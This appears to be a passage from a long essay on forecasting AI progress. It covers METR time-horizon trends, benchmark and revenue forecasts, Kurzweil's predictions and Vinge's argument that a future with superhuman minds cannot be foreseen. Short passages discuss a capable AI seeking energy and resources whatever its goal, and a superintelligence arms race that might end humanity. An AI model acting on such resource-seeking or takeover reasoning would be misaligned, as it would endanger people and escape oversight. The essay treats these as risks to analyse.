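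The table combines four readings from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), one from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and the latest from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
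| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a work week | Not given |

The intervals widen because METR had few long tasks. At the start of 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. By May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November, adding tasks that take people far longer.

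### Fitting the line

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and O'Neill and colleagues show how to calculate a doubling time from its slope. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, measured in days. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the slope. Putting the highest and lowest plausible slopes into the same formula gives the margin of error. For the horizon at 80 percent success, 32 measurements up to November 2025 gave a doubling time of 6.8 months, with an interval from 6.0 to 7.8 months.

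METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time at about seven months. By November 2026, according to Faisal, it was about 3.6 months. After *t* months, a quantity that doubles every *T* months has multiplied by 2^(*t*/*T*), and because *T* is in the exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect. Suppose the horizon starts at 40 hours:

| Doubling time | Rise over two years | Horizon after two years |
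|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 430 hours, or 11 work weeks |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 2,560 hours, more than a working year |
| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 4,060 hours, about two working years |

The margin of error compounds in the same way. For models released since 2023, METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time was 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. That implies that the length of tasks AI can do would rise between 23-fold and 113-fold over two years, and between about 540-fold and nearly 13,000-fold over four. After ten years of doubling every 3.6 months, an AI would be able to do tasks that take one person 200 million working years, and it isn't clear that any such tasks exist. A forecaster should stop extrapolating long before that, at the point where the two ends of the interval would require different plans.

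Even a proper interval covers only some of the risk that a forecast is wrong. METR's interval shows how much the slope might change with a different sample of tasks and attempts, assuming the trend continues. The 1960 population formula also came with a margin of error, and no adjustment within that margin would have made its forecast correct.

Some measurement errors have little effect on a trend's estimated growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. Multiplying every value by the same number moves a line on a logarithmic scale up or down without changing its slope.

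Changing the tasks is more serious, because it can change the slope of the trend. When METR replaced and added tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-4 fell by more than a third and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. Over two years, the shorter doubling time produces a 48-fold rise instead of a 21-fold one.

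Equal steps on the chart may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long barely differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the scale. The later rise from about five hours to a work week, three doublings in roughly a year, lies entirely above that range, so the same effect can't explain it.

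### Which years to fit

In 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to then much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejected the S-curve because, before growth slows, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

But a true exponential has a constant doubling time, and the doubling time of this trend has shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A hyperbola would produce shrinking doubling times, but so would a single, lasting change in slope around 2024. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, and the latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so there is no clear sign of further shortening. That fits a single change a little better, though the estimates are too rough to rule out continuing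 acceleration.

A small test of METR's three January estimates is to extend each for one year from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours and compare the result with the work week (about 40 hours) that models had reached by November.

| Models fitted | Doubling time | Forecast one year on |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 92 hours |

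The middle estimate did very well, though perhaps by luck, because the November reading is so rough. All three estimates came from straight lines through the same chart, yet they differed by a factor of almost five after one year. A line fitted to more years has a steadier slope, but the earlier years may reflect conditions that no longer apply. With fewer years, a forecaster detects a change in trend sooner but also mistakes some noise for a change.

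The reason for a break in a trend matters as much as its date. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If the speed-up was a one-time boost from better training methods, a forecaster should extend the new slope, but if AI is improving AI, the slope may keep rising.

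### What drives the growth

A fitted line contains no explanation of why the quantity rises, so it gives no warning when the cause runs out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make this point about their own forecast. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. Their formula for a model's score on a test is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

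where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, *α* reflects how spread out the test's questions are, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Since many models took several of the tests, the overlaps are enough to place all the models and tests on one scale, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met.

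On that scale the best models improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues also found that each unit multiplies METR's time horizon by about 40, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The same progress is therefore linear on one measure and exponential on the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither measure is the right one, because no measure of AI has even steps the way a thermometer does. People who argue about whether AI is "improving exponentially" may therefore be arguing about units. The choice of measure matters less for detecting a change in the trend, since a bend in the straight line would also change the doubling time.

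Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive because something might slow the causes of progress.

One cause is more computing power. O'Neill and colleagues found that the computing used to train leading models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024, or almost fivefold a year. Another is better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that this efficiency improved about sixfold a year. If both rates held, effective computing power would grow nearly thirtyfold a year, and algorithms would account for slightly more than half of the doublings.

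In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms a larger role. Kaplan writes that they have dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders typically assumed. Someone who forecast those models' capabilities by extending a chart of training compute would have underestimated them. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in training compute.

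Kaplan mainly discusses a different quantity, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It falls along a smooth curve and is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be at that point. It doesn't measure the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5. A forecaster using only loss during those years would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

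### Two good trends, two different futures

The choice of which quantity to extend can determine a forecast. American income per person has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for about 150 years, and AI's time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. Someone who extends the income trend to 2036 would predict a country about a fifth richer and otherwise familiar, while someone who extends the time horizon would predict machines that can do any project a large company could plan. Both are following the data, and the disagreement over growth in the 2030s is largely between people who extend the income trend and people who extend the time horizon.

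Neither chart shows how much output a longer time horizon produces, so analyzing either line more carefully won't reconcile the two. The income trend has held for 150 years, but that doesn't settle the matter, because no technology during that time could do most of the work that people do.

Even within AI, results on tasks with checkable answers differ greatly from results on ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two that led Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

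Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used Epoch's index to estimate that the leading models' time horizon at 80 percent success was 26.7 hours in September 2026. Data from work inside OpenAI implied about 12 minutes, a ratio of 133. When Naam compared the same models in both sources, the ratio fell to 33. Naam also found that the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

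The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and probably too high. Another forecaster, Benjamin Todd, thought in October that METR's 80 percent horizon was on course for about 6 hours by the end of the year, which would make the gap thirtyfold. An 80 percent standard is also hard to meet on real work. If more than a fifth of requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information, the model can't reach 80 percent however short the tasks are. Although the internal figures are therefore poor evidence about the longest job an AI can do, they strongly suggest that an office can't hand over its work at the rate METR's chart might imply, which is closer to what an economic forecaster needs to know.

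The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents produce work at least as good as a professional's on real freelance projects, which makes it closer to paid work than most tests. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

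The forecast for the next thirteen months depends on how the trend is extended. Adding the same number of points gives a score of 80 percent, while multiplying by the same factor gives 682 percent, which is impossible. Because the score can't exceed 100 percent, it needs an S-curve, and the usual method is to extend the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose about 27-fold, and another 27-fold rise would bring the score to 95 percent. But two data points are too few to show which curve is right, and the second depends on one model that scored twice as high as its rivals.

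### Forecasts that have come due

Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

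| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

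Todd had been more optimistic than most. The FrontierMath forecast, from August 2025, predicted that models would not reach 97 percent until 2030. Todd gives two reasons for the error. It was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as equivalent to a rise from 10 to 12, when a doubling from 10 to 20 would have been a better match. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

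Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, and gave a 20 percent chance of more than 40 hours. Within two months Cotra thought the forecast was much too low, and by November models' time horizons were near 40 hours.

In both cases the forecaster would have done better to extend the recent slope without adjusting it. People who expected progress to be faster than that slope did even worse. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that larger training runs would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that progress would accelerate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*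 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the expected pace, an estimate that Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75 percent in July. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

So recent trends have beaten judgement in these cases, with some qualifications. The right stretch of years is easy to pick afterwards, but in January 2026 METR's published slopes led to forecasts of 19, 37 or 92 hours, depending on the years used. The questions also overlap. If AI advances quickly, people who expected slow progress will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so their many misses are closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones. Todd's review also covers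 a period in which the trend happened to hold. A similar review of population forecasts, done in 1975, would have made von Foerster's look accurate.

For some results, forecasters had no past trend to extend. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and a mathematician working with Claude models settled another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had put the chance of AI solving any of them by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Extending the past record would have predicted no solutions, because AI had never solved one. The Remote Labor Index also gave forecasters no trend to extend at first, because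 it had no earlier scores.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, which the old trend also implied.

Refusing outright to extrapolate has also fared badly. danluu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, an AI critic, described Meta as a dying company. Meta's revenue grew by 22 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

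### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil built a career on extending trends, and some of his predictions can now be checked. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers, but in 2009 they still typed most of it.

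Chess programs' ratings rose smoothly for decades, and the goal was a higher rating on the same scale. Widespread use of dictation depended on whether people wanted to talk to their computers all day, which nobody could have predicted from processor speeds. Todd's results show the same difference. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve but were roughly right about how little the economy would change.

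A few examples can't establish a success rate. In 2022, danluu reviewed futurists' predictions, including Kurzweil's, and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. That record is poor by the standard applied to Todd and Cotra, and the errors were often in the opposite direction.

Two of Kurzweil's best-known predictions, human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, are still open. The first looked extravagant in 1999, but the AI Futures Project now expects human-level AI sooner than that. If the 2029 prediction comes true, Kurzweil will deserve credit for naming the date thirty years ahead, though one success among so many predictions would be weak evidence for the others. The 2045 prediction will be hard to score unless someone specifies which measurement would count as a singularity.

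### Why forecasters still disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for a tournament about the long-run effects of technology. For one question, they estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median estimate was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among experts, according to Asterisk.

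The organisers had designed the tournament to bring people's views closer together. Participants had to explain their reasoning and read each other's arguments, and they could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters had lowered their estimate to 2.5 percent and the experts had not changed theirs, so the gap between the groups had grown from fivefold to tenfold.

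The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI to see whether spending more time on one question would bring their forecasts closer together. They worked through each other's arguments for 20 to 80 hours over two months. Their forecasts didn't converge, even though each side could by then summarise the other's case to the other's satisfaction.

Asterisk argues that the two sides disagree because the arguments are too weak to change their strong starting beliefs. A model like Jones and Tonetti's leads to explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives neither side much reason to change its mind. People's beliefs about growth come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI.

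Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how this can happen without anyone being stubborn. It multiplies a person's odds by how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The superforecaster's 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19, and the expert's 25 percent is 1 to 3. Suppose both learn something that is twice as likely if the world is heading for explosive growth. The superforecaster moves to 9.5 percent and the expert to 40 percent. Both have doubled their odds, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 30. Evidence that is a hundred times likelier would move them to 84 and 97 percent, close enough to agree about most decisions.

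That explains a persistent gap, but it doesn't quite explain the tournament, where one side halved its estimate after hearing arguments that did not persuade the other. A starting belief about growth also depends partly on which trend a person considers relevant. The superforecasters' low figure is natural for someone who starts from two centuries of economic output, and the experts' figure is natural for someone who starts from what computers can do.

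Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have since been settled. The institute's 2025 review found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. An AI did so in July 2025. Across all the settled questions, many of which were not about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better forecast on the Olympiad is a reason to trust them somewhat more about what AI will be able to do, but it is weaker evidence about growth, which also depends on everything needed to turn AI's abilities into economic output. A single year of 15 percent growth would settle the growth question in the experts' favour, but the superforecasters' forecast can't be confirmed until 2100.

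## Whether the future beyond a singularity can be foreseen

Vernor Vinge argued that people today can't say anything useful about a world with minds far more capable than theirs. He used "singularity" to mean the point past which nobody can foresee events, whatever happens to growth rates. Any forecast for 2100 assumes that people can say something useful about that year, even though such minds may exist by then.

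### Vinge's argument

Vinge first encountered the problem early in his career, when he tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. In his account, quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the reply, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who gives a character a higher IQ still can't supply the thoughts that would go with it.

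By 1993, when Vinge wrote his essay, he thought the difficulty had spread to everyone who wrote technically careful science fiction. These writers "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed superhuman minds millions of years away, but now even a story about an interplanetary empire seemed to be set after such minds had taken over. Put as steps, the argument runs:

1. If technology keeps advancing, people will create minds more intelligent than their own.
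2. Those minds will then drive events.
3. Nobody can model a mind more intelligent than their own.
4. Forecasts therefore stop working at the point where such minds take over.

In the essay, Vinge supported the first step with the trend in computer hardware and the second with an analogy. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines would be faster still. He said less about the third step, but he distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs at high speed, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a different kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast, would reach any human insight in a thousand years. Forecasters could in principle match the reasoning of a merely fast mind by working longer, so the third step is most convincing for the strong kind.

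Yudkowsky gave the usual argument for the third step in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). A person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. The strongest form of this view is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky pointed out that this contradicts another popular idea about the singularity, that one can extend Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI and describe the world of 2099.

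LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* makes the same argument in general terms, that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would be superintelligent too. That is true, but it shows only that people can't predict everything a superintelligence does. Vinge's conclusion depends on the much stronger claim that they can't predict anything important about it.

### Singularities and horizons in physics

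Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" partly from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1998 he explained that he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He was not claiming that anything would become infinite.

That is close to how physicists use the term. The equations of relativity cannot predict what happens at a singularity, for example because the curvature of space-time becomes infinite in them. Many physicists take this as a sign that the theory is incomplete and that a better one would describe what happens there.

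A black hole's event horizon hides its interior because no signal from inside the horizon can reach an outside observer. Relativity still predicts what would happen to someone who fell through the horizon, and its predictions fail only further in, at the singularity. Physicists also study hypothetical "naked" singularities, which an observer could see because they have no horizon. Relativity's predictions would fail there too, so the limit on calculation comes from the singularity rather than the horizon.

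Vinge's claim that models will fail is like a singularity, and his opaque wall is like an event horizon. The horizon is a poor match for history, because people who live through the arrival of superhuman AI will see at least some of what follows. The singularity is a better match, but it describes a fault in a model. For example, longitude has no definite value at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet, but a person walking there notices nothing odd, and a different map describes the pole well.

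Physicists once had similar trouble with black holes. In the coordinates they first used, the formulas become infinite at the event horizon, which made the horizon look like a singularity. In 1958 David Finkelstein used other coordinates to show that the horizon is a boundary that things can cross in only one direction. Similarly, the 1960 population formula gave an infinite population for November 2026, but only the formula failed.

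The comparison with physics therefore doesn't support the third step, which has to rest on what we know about predicting intelligent behaviour. People may still be unable to understand a world run by superhuman minds.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play a lesser grandmaster, and asks what the spectator's belief that Kasparov is better means. The spectator can't tell the two levels of skill apart and would guess the same move for either player, whichever looks best to a weak player. But the spectator can predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

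Forecasting the moves is much harder than forecasting the result. If the spectator has a one in three chance of guessing each of Kasparov's moves, the chance of guessing forty in a row is 1 in 3⁴⁰, or about one in 12 billion billion. Yet the spectator could reasonably be 90 percent sure who will win.

Arbital sharpens the contrast with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, a human opponent writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the opponent should expect to do far worse against Deep Blue. A surprising move that seems to give away the queen is probably a blunder from RandomBlue, but from Deep Blue it probably means the opponent has missed something.

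So the third step is right about individual moves, at least in games too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states this condition explicitly. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet it, because anyone can learn the best moves and hold a superhuman player to a draw. Even in chess, the obstacle is partly time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone working through its program by hand at one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

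Predicting the result also requires knowing something about the agent's goals and abilities. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict the arrival, because the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets. A visitor who didn't know whether the driver was a friend or a kidnapper couldn't tell from the driver's skill where the car was going. No rules determine a superintelligence's goals in the way the rules of chess determine what a player is trying to do.

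Knowing how skilled Kasparov is also doesn't let anyone confidently predict the winner when he plays an equally strong opponent. Similarly, a world with many competing superhuman minds could be harder to foresee than a world with one.

Chess also limits what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice who can't imagine what a chess program will do on the board still knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. Outside a game, nobody has a complete list of the possible actions.

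Arbital argues that some predictions are possible even when a mind's goal is unknown. Someone who found a giant alien machine might recognise pipes and superconducting cables and work out that it was moving energy efficiently, without learning what the energy was for. Similarly, almost any ambitious goal requires energy and materials, so a very capable mind can be expected to seek them. But a machine whose goal was to cure every disease and one whose goal was to get rid of people might both begin by building power stations, so people could not use this prediction to tell whether a machine was a threat to them.

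### What physics and economics still rule out

In 1998 Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects the 13 responses, Vinge's replies and a selection from two weeks of open debate. This group mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas the audiences Vinge was used to doubted that machines could ever match people.

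The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no mind will ever do it. In 1982 two groups of researchers found that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Vinge had once suggested that a post-singularity world could achieve any goal that people could state and objectively measure, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social and political institutions, which matter more to most people than these physical limits.

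Economics gets closer to those questions. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) treats growth as a matter of supply and demand for investment. Technology determines the returns on investment, and human nature determines how much people are willing to invest. Growth stays slow while human impatience limits returns, and speeds up once the world's total wealth becomes the main limit on investment. Hanson thought historical trends pointed to this faster growth in about a century and a half, and that a new technology could bring it sooner only by greatly raising the rate of return.

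This reasoning doesn't require anyone to guess a superhuman's thoughts. But the supply half of the model relies on human impatience, and superhuman investors might be far more patient. The rule that someone has to build a factory before it can produce anything should be more likely to hold after a singularity than a pattern in how people save.

Hanson also rejected Vinge's comparison of people trying to understand superhumans with goldfish trying to understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people already reason about many kinds of mind unlike their own. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer, though he still intuitively favoured the strong claim. He had also come to think that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than that of a human mind, but have extraordinarily good intuition to draw on.

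In the 1998 open debate on the Extropians email list, Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people fairly well at the level of detail they need. Butterflies avoid humans as they avoid other large animals, and lice and ants have long thrived alongside us. This is only mildly comforting, because insects' instincts fail when someone drains the marsh or sprays the field, which can wipe them out.

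During the discussion Vinge reduced his position to saying that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than that of the past. Hanson accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and found the milder wording hard to object to. By the end of the exchange Hanson was exasperated, and complained on the Extropians email list that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair, because the milder claim is probably true but would be very hard to refute. Nobody has proposed a way to measure how understandable progress is.

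### Planning for a wall and planning for fog

Anders Sandberg worried that calling the future unpredictable ends all inquiry, much as "It is the Will of God" does in religion. Hanson repeated the point to Vinge and asked him to rebuke fans who scolded others for analysing what might come after a singularity. Vinge answered that he liked such speculation himself, and that if change came slowly enough, it was "a matter of life and death".

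Vinge had already assumed some foresight in his 1993 essay. He argued that people couldn't prevent the singularity but did have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and could make a better outcome more likely, though he conceded that the right nudge might be hard to identify. Nick Bostrom objected in the 1998 discussion that if the future beyond the singularity were completely unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try, because no initial conditions would look better than any others. Planners who accepted complete unpredictability would have to ignore every effect of their actions after the singularity, so they would make the same plans as people who expected the world to end on that date.

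Trend forecasts also become useless eventually. If METR's shortest and longest plausible doubling times for AI's time horizon each held for eight years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of more than 570, which is little better than having no forecast. Such a range also assumes that the trend continues, so a warning that it might break, as the trend in population growth did, can be more useful than a narrower range.

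Vinge's argument works well as a warning of that kind because it gives a specific reason why old regularities might fail. Minds that had no part in producing the past data would be making the decisions. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. Such results are a good reason to distrust detailed predictions of what a superhuman system will do, but they still allow forecasts of outcomes, such as predicting that Kasparov will win a chess game without predicting his moves.

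A planner can combine the warning with a trend by assigning a probability to the trend breaking. Suppose a forecast gives a range that should contain the result 90 percent of the time if the trend lasts. Suppose also that the trend has a 2 percent chance of breaking each year, and that the result always falls outside the range if the trend breaks.

| Years ahead | Chance the trend still applies | Chance the result is within the range |
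|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 74% |
| 25 | 60% | 54% |
| 50 | 36% | 33% |

On these assumptions, a power station that pays for itself in ten years is a reasonable investment, but one that needs fifty years of familiar conditions to do so is a poor one. Someone who expects a break sooner can assume a higher yearly risk and get a different answer. Without a date or probability, the claim that the future after the singularity is unknowable doesn't help anyone choose between the two power stations.

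For planning, Vinge set aside his claim that the future beyond a singularity can't be foreseen and used scenarios with no singularity, a fast takeoff or a slow takeoff. He also listed signs of which was coming. If programmers kept designing software by conventional, predictable methods, he would bet that large systems would collapse under their own complexity and no singularity would occur. If the most powerful systems of ten or fifteen years later were best described in biological terms, a singularity was more likely. This was a good sign to watch, since the neural network AlexNet appeared fourteen years later and developers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. His other signs included lasting unemployment caused by technology and research groups that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers.

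Vinge also described a fast takeoff during an arms race, which he considered one of the few really deadly possibilities. Two states would each believe that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, and each would take greater risks as the race neared its end. He thought this might cause human extinction. Governments could try to prevent such a race without knowing what the winning machine would do.

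## Apocalypse as revelation

"Apocalypse" originally meant an uncovering or revelation, from the Greek verb *apokalyptein*. This is almost the opposite of Vinge's singularity, which he thought would hide the future. Most critics who compare the singularity with an apocalypse mean religious beliefs about the end of the world, and they are criticizing the idea of a sudden jump into a new order. A few writers use the older meaning instead and ask what AI reveals about the society building it.

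### From uncovering to catastrophe

Two researchers trace the history of the word "apocalypse" in The Conversation. In the *Protagoras*, Plato used the related Greek verb literally, for a doctor asking a patient to uncover his body for an examination, and figuratively, for asking someone to reveal his thoughts. New Testament authors used the noun *apokalypsis* for the revelation of God's plan for the world, and it is the first word of the Book of Revelation in Greek. That book is full of plagues, beasts and battles, and the word's meaning gradually shifted from an unveiling to disasters like the ones the book describes.

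According to Patheos' *AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, the *Oxford English Dictionary* lists the older senses of "apocalyptic" first and added the sense of a global disaster only in March 2008, as a draft. Journalists had been using that sense for decades. The researchers in The Conversation searched three large American newspapers from 1980 to 2023, leaving out religion and entertainment. They found 9,380 articles that used "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" and mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war was the topic mentioned most often until the end of the Cold War. In 2023, for the first time, more of the articles mentioned AI than nuclear weapons. These counts show what people fear, which can differ a good deal from what is most dangerous.

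The modern meaning also leaves out the hopeful part of the old one. *Biblical Apocalypse* (Denova, 2021) explains that Jewish tradition understood the "final days" as the end of a corrupt age and its replacement by God's kingdom on earth, never as complete annihilation.

### What ancient apocalypses contained

By the 1970s scholars were using "apocalyptic" for a type of book, a set of beliefs and a kind of social movement, often without saying which. John Collins (1979), in *Apocalypse*, tried to settle at least what the books had in common. He and four colleagues surveyed the texts from about 250 BCE to 250 CE that anyone had plausibly called apocalypses. The definition he drew from them has four parts:

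- A story describes how somebody received a revelation.
- An otherworldly being, most often an angel, passes the revelation to a human.
- The revelation discloses a final salvation that is still to come.
- It also discloses a supernatural world that exists already.

Some of these books describe journeys through heaven or hell, and some deal only with what happens to a person after death. Many therefore give no schedule for the end of the world. Books like Daniel, which review history and lead up to a final crisis, are the best-known type but make up only about a third of the Jewish apocalypses in the survey. Some Gnostic texts, whose authors sought salvation through secret knowledge, do end with the destruction of the world and no renewal, so the modern meaning of the word has some ancient support.

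Other scholars later added a purpose to the definition. In the version that Felix Just reprints, an apocalypse is meant to interpret people's present circumstances and change how they behave. In *The Genre Apocalypse Reconsidered*, Collins (2016) acknowledged that genres have unclear boundaries and that some works fit his definition without being typical.

Historical apocalypses were often written under the name of a revered figure from the distant past, who "predicts" events that had already happened. Daniel, for example, is set under Babylonian rule, but Denova dates it to the period of Greek rule centuries later. Collins explains that these reviews of history served to show that the end was near. They presumably also made the remaining predictions more believable, since everything predicted up to the reader's own day had come true.

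A curve fitted to historical data can have the same effect without anyone intending to deceive. The 1960 population equation matched past data so closely that it seemed to have a record of correct predictions, although it had not yet predicted anything.

### The singularity as a religious story

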